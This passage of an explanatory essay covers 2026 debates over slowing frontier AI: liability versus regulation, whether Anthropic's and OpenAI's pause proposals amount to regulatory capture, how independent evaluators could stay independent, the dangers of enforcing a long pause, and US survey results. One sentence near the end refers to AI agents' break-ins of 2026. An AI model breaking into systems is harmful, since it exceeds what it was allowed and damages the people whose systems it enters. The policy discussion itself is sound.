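Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks had already asked in September why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he suggests that fears about AI are overblown and "becoming a panic". He would rely on product liability rather than government approval, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Europe's stricter liability rules start on 9 December.

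Sacks is right that companies can slow down without permission, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. But competition limits how long they can do so, and liability offers little protection against extinction.

Some critics who want more regulation distrust the companies too. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is wrong to oppose regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suspect the two companies want a slowdown because they are spending money so fast, and argue that the government could use existing laws.

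Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks his commercial ambitions come first. Anthropic was winning the race in September and still preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make competitors adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses.

Karpf also doubts that evaluators working inside a company would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators paid a fifth of that would eventually apply for those jobs, and evaluators paid the same would depend on money from people with a stake in Anthropic. Karpf compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001.

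Karpf's objection is strongest against the voluntary scheme Amodei proposed in September. Amodei compared it to banking, where supervisors work inside some banks, and Karpf replied that bank supervision works only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. The law Amodei outlined in November would make outside evaluation compulsory. Congress could go further by paying the evaluators from public funds and barring them for a few years from joining the companies.

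A company can support a good rule for selfish reasons, so it helps to ask who would lose under the rule. Making every developer wait equally long would keep the leaders ahead, which fits the accusation of regulatory capture. A leader would give better evidence of sincerity by accepting a rule that hurt it more than its rivals. The companies had not gained much control over regulation by September, when PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described their warnings meeting political resistance in Washington.

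### Could enforcing a long pause be dangerous?

A long pause might give too much power to governments. Barnett argued in 2023 that any country could get very rich by breaking a pause, much as tax havens profit from other countries' taxes. The falling cost of computation would also make a pause harder to enforce. If governments made chips 11 times as expensive, the old price would return in about a decade at the rate computation has got cheaper since 1945. Barnett thinks that holding AI back for more than a few decades would probably take a global police state.

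Bostrom lists similar dangers. Enforcement could push the world towards totalitarianism, and an exemption for national security could move AI into military programmes that the public can't see. A short pause could also become permanent. Barnett gives the example of Germany, which suspended some nuclear power in 2011 for a planned three months and eventually closed all its plants.

One reply to Barnett is that countries would end a pause rather than accept a police state. This makes totalitarianism less likely, but it also means a very long pause would probably fail. Another reply is that racing ahead could also concentrate power, since a single company or government might control the only superintelligence. A pause of a year or two would need much less surveillance than one lasting decades, because inspectors could focus on large data centres.

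Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use the time its lead gives it to work on safety, because this requires no enforcement agency and ends when a rival catches up. If neither the United States nor China had a lead, they could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle. A fixed end date would make a permanent ban less likely.

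### What does the public want?

Most Americans preferred caution to speed in two surveys from 2025. Gallup asked about 3,100 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer such rules. Of those surveyed, 80% chose keeping the rules and 9% chose speed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 adults that autumn. In that survey, 64% said superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable, while 5% supported fast development without regulation.

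Neither question mentioned that a delay could postpone cures or let China take the lead. Gallup's question also combined safety with data security, which people may want for unrelated reasons. The surveys are good evidence that Americans don't want speed regardless of the consequences, but they can't show how long a delay people would accept. Both surveys predate the AI agents' break-ins of 2026.

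A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear from experts on both sides before voting, would give a better idea of how the public weighs these costs. It would need members from many countries, because Americans are only about 4% of the people the decision would affect.
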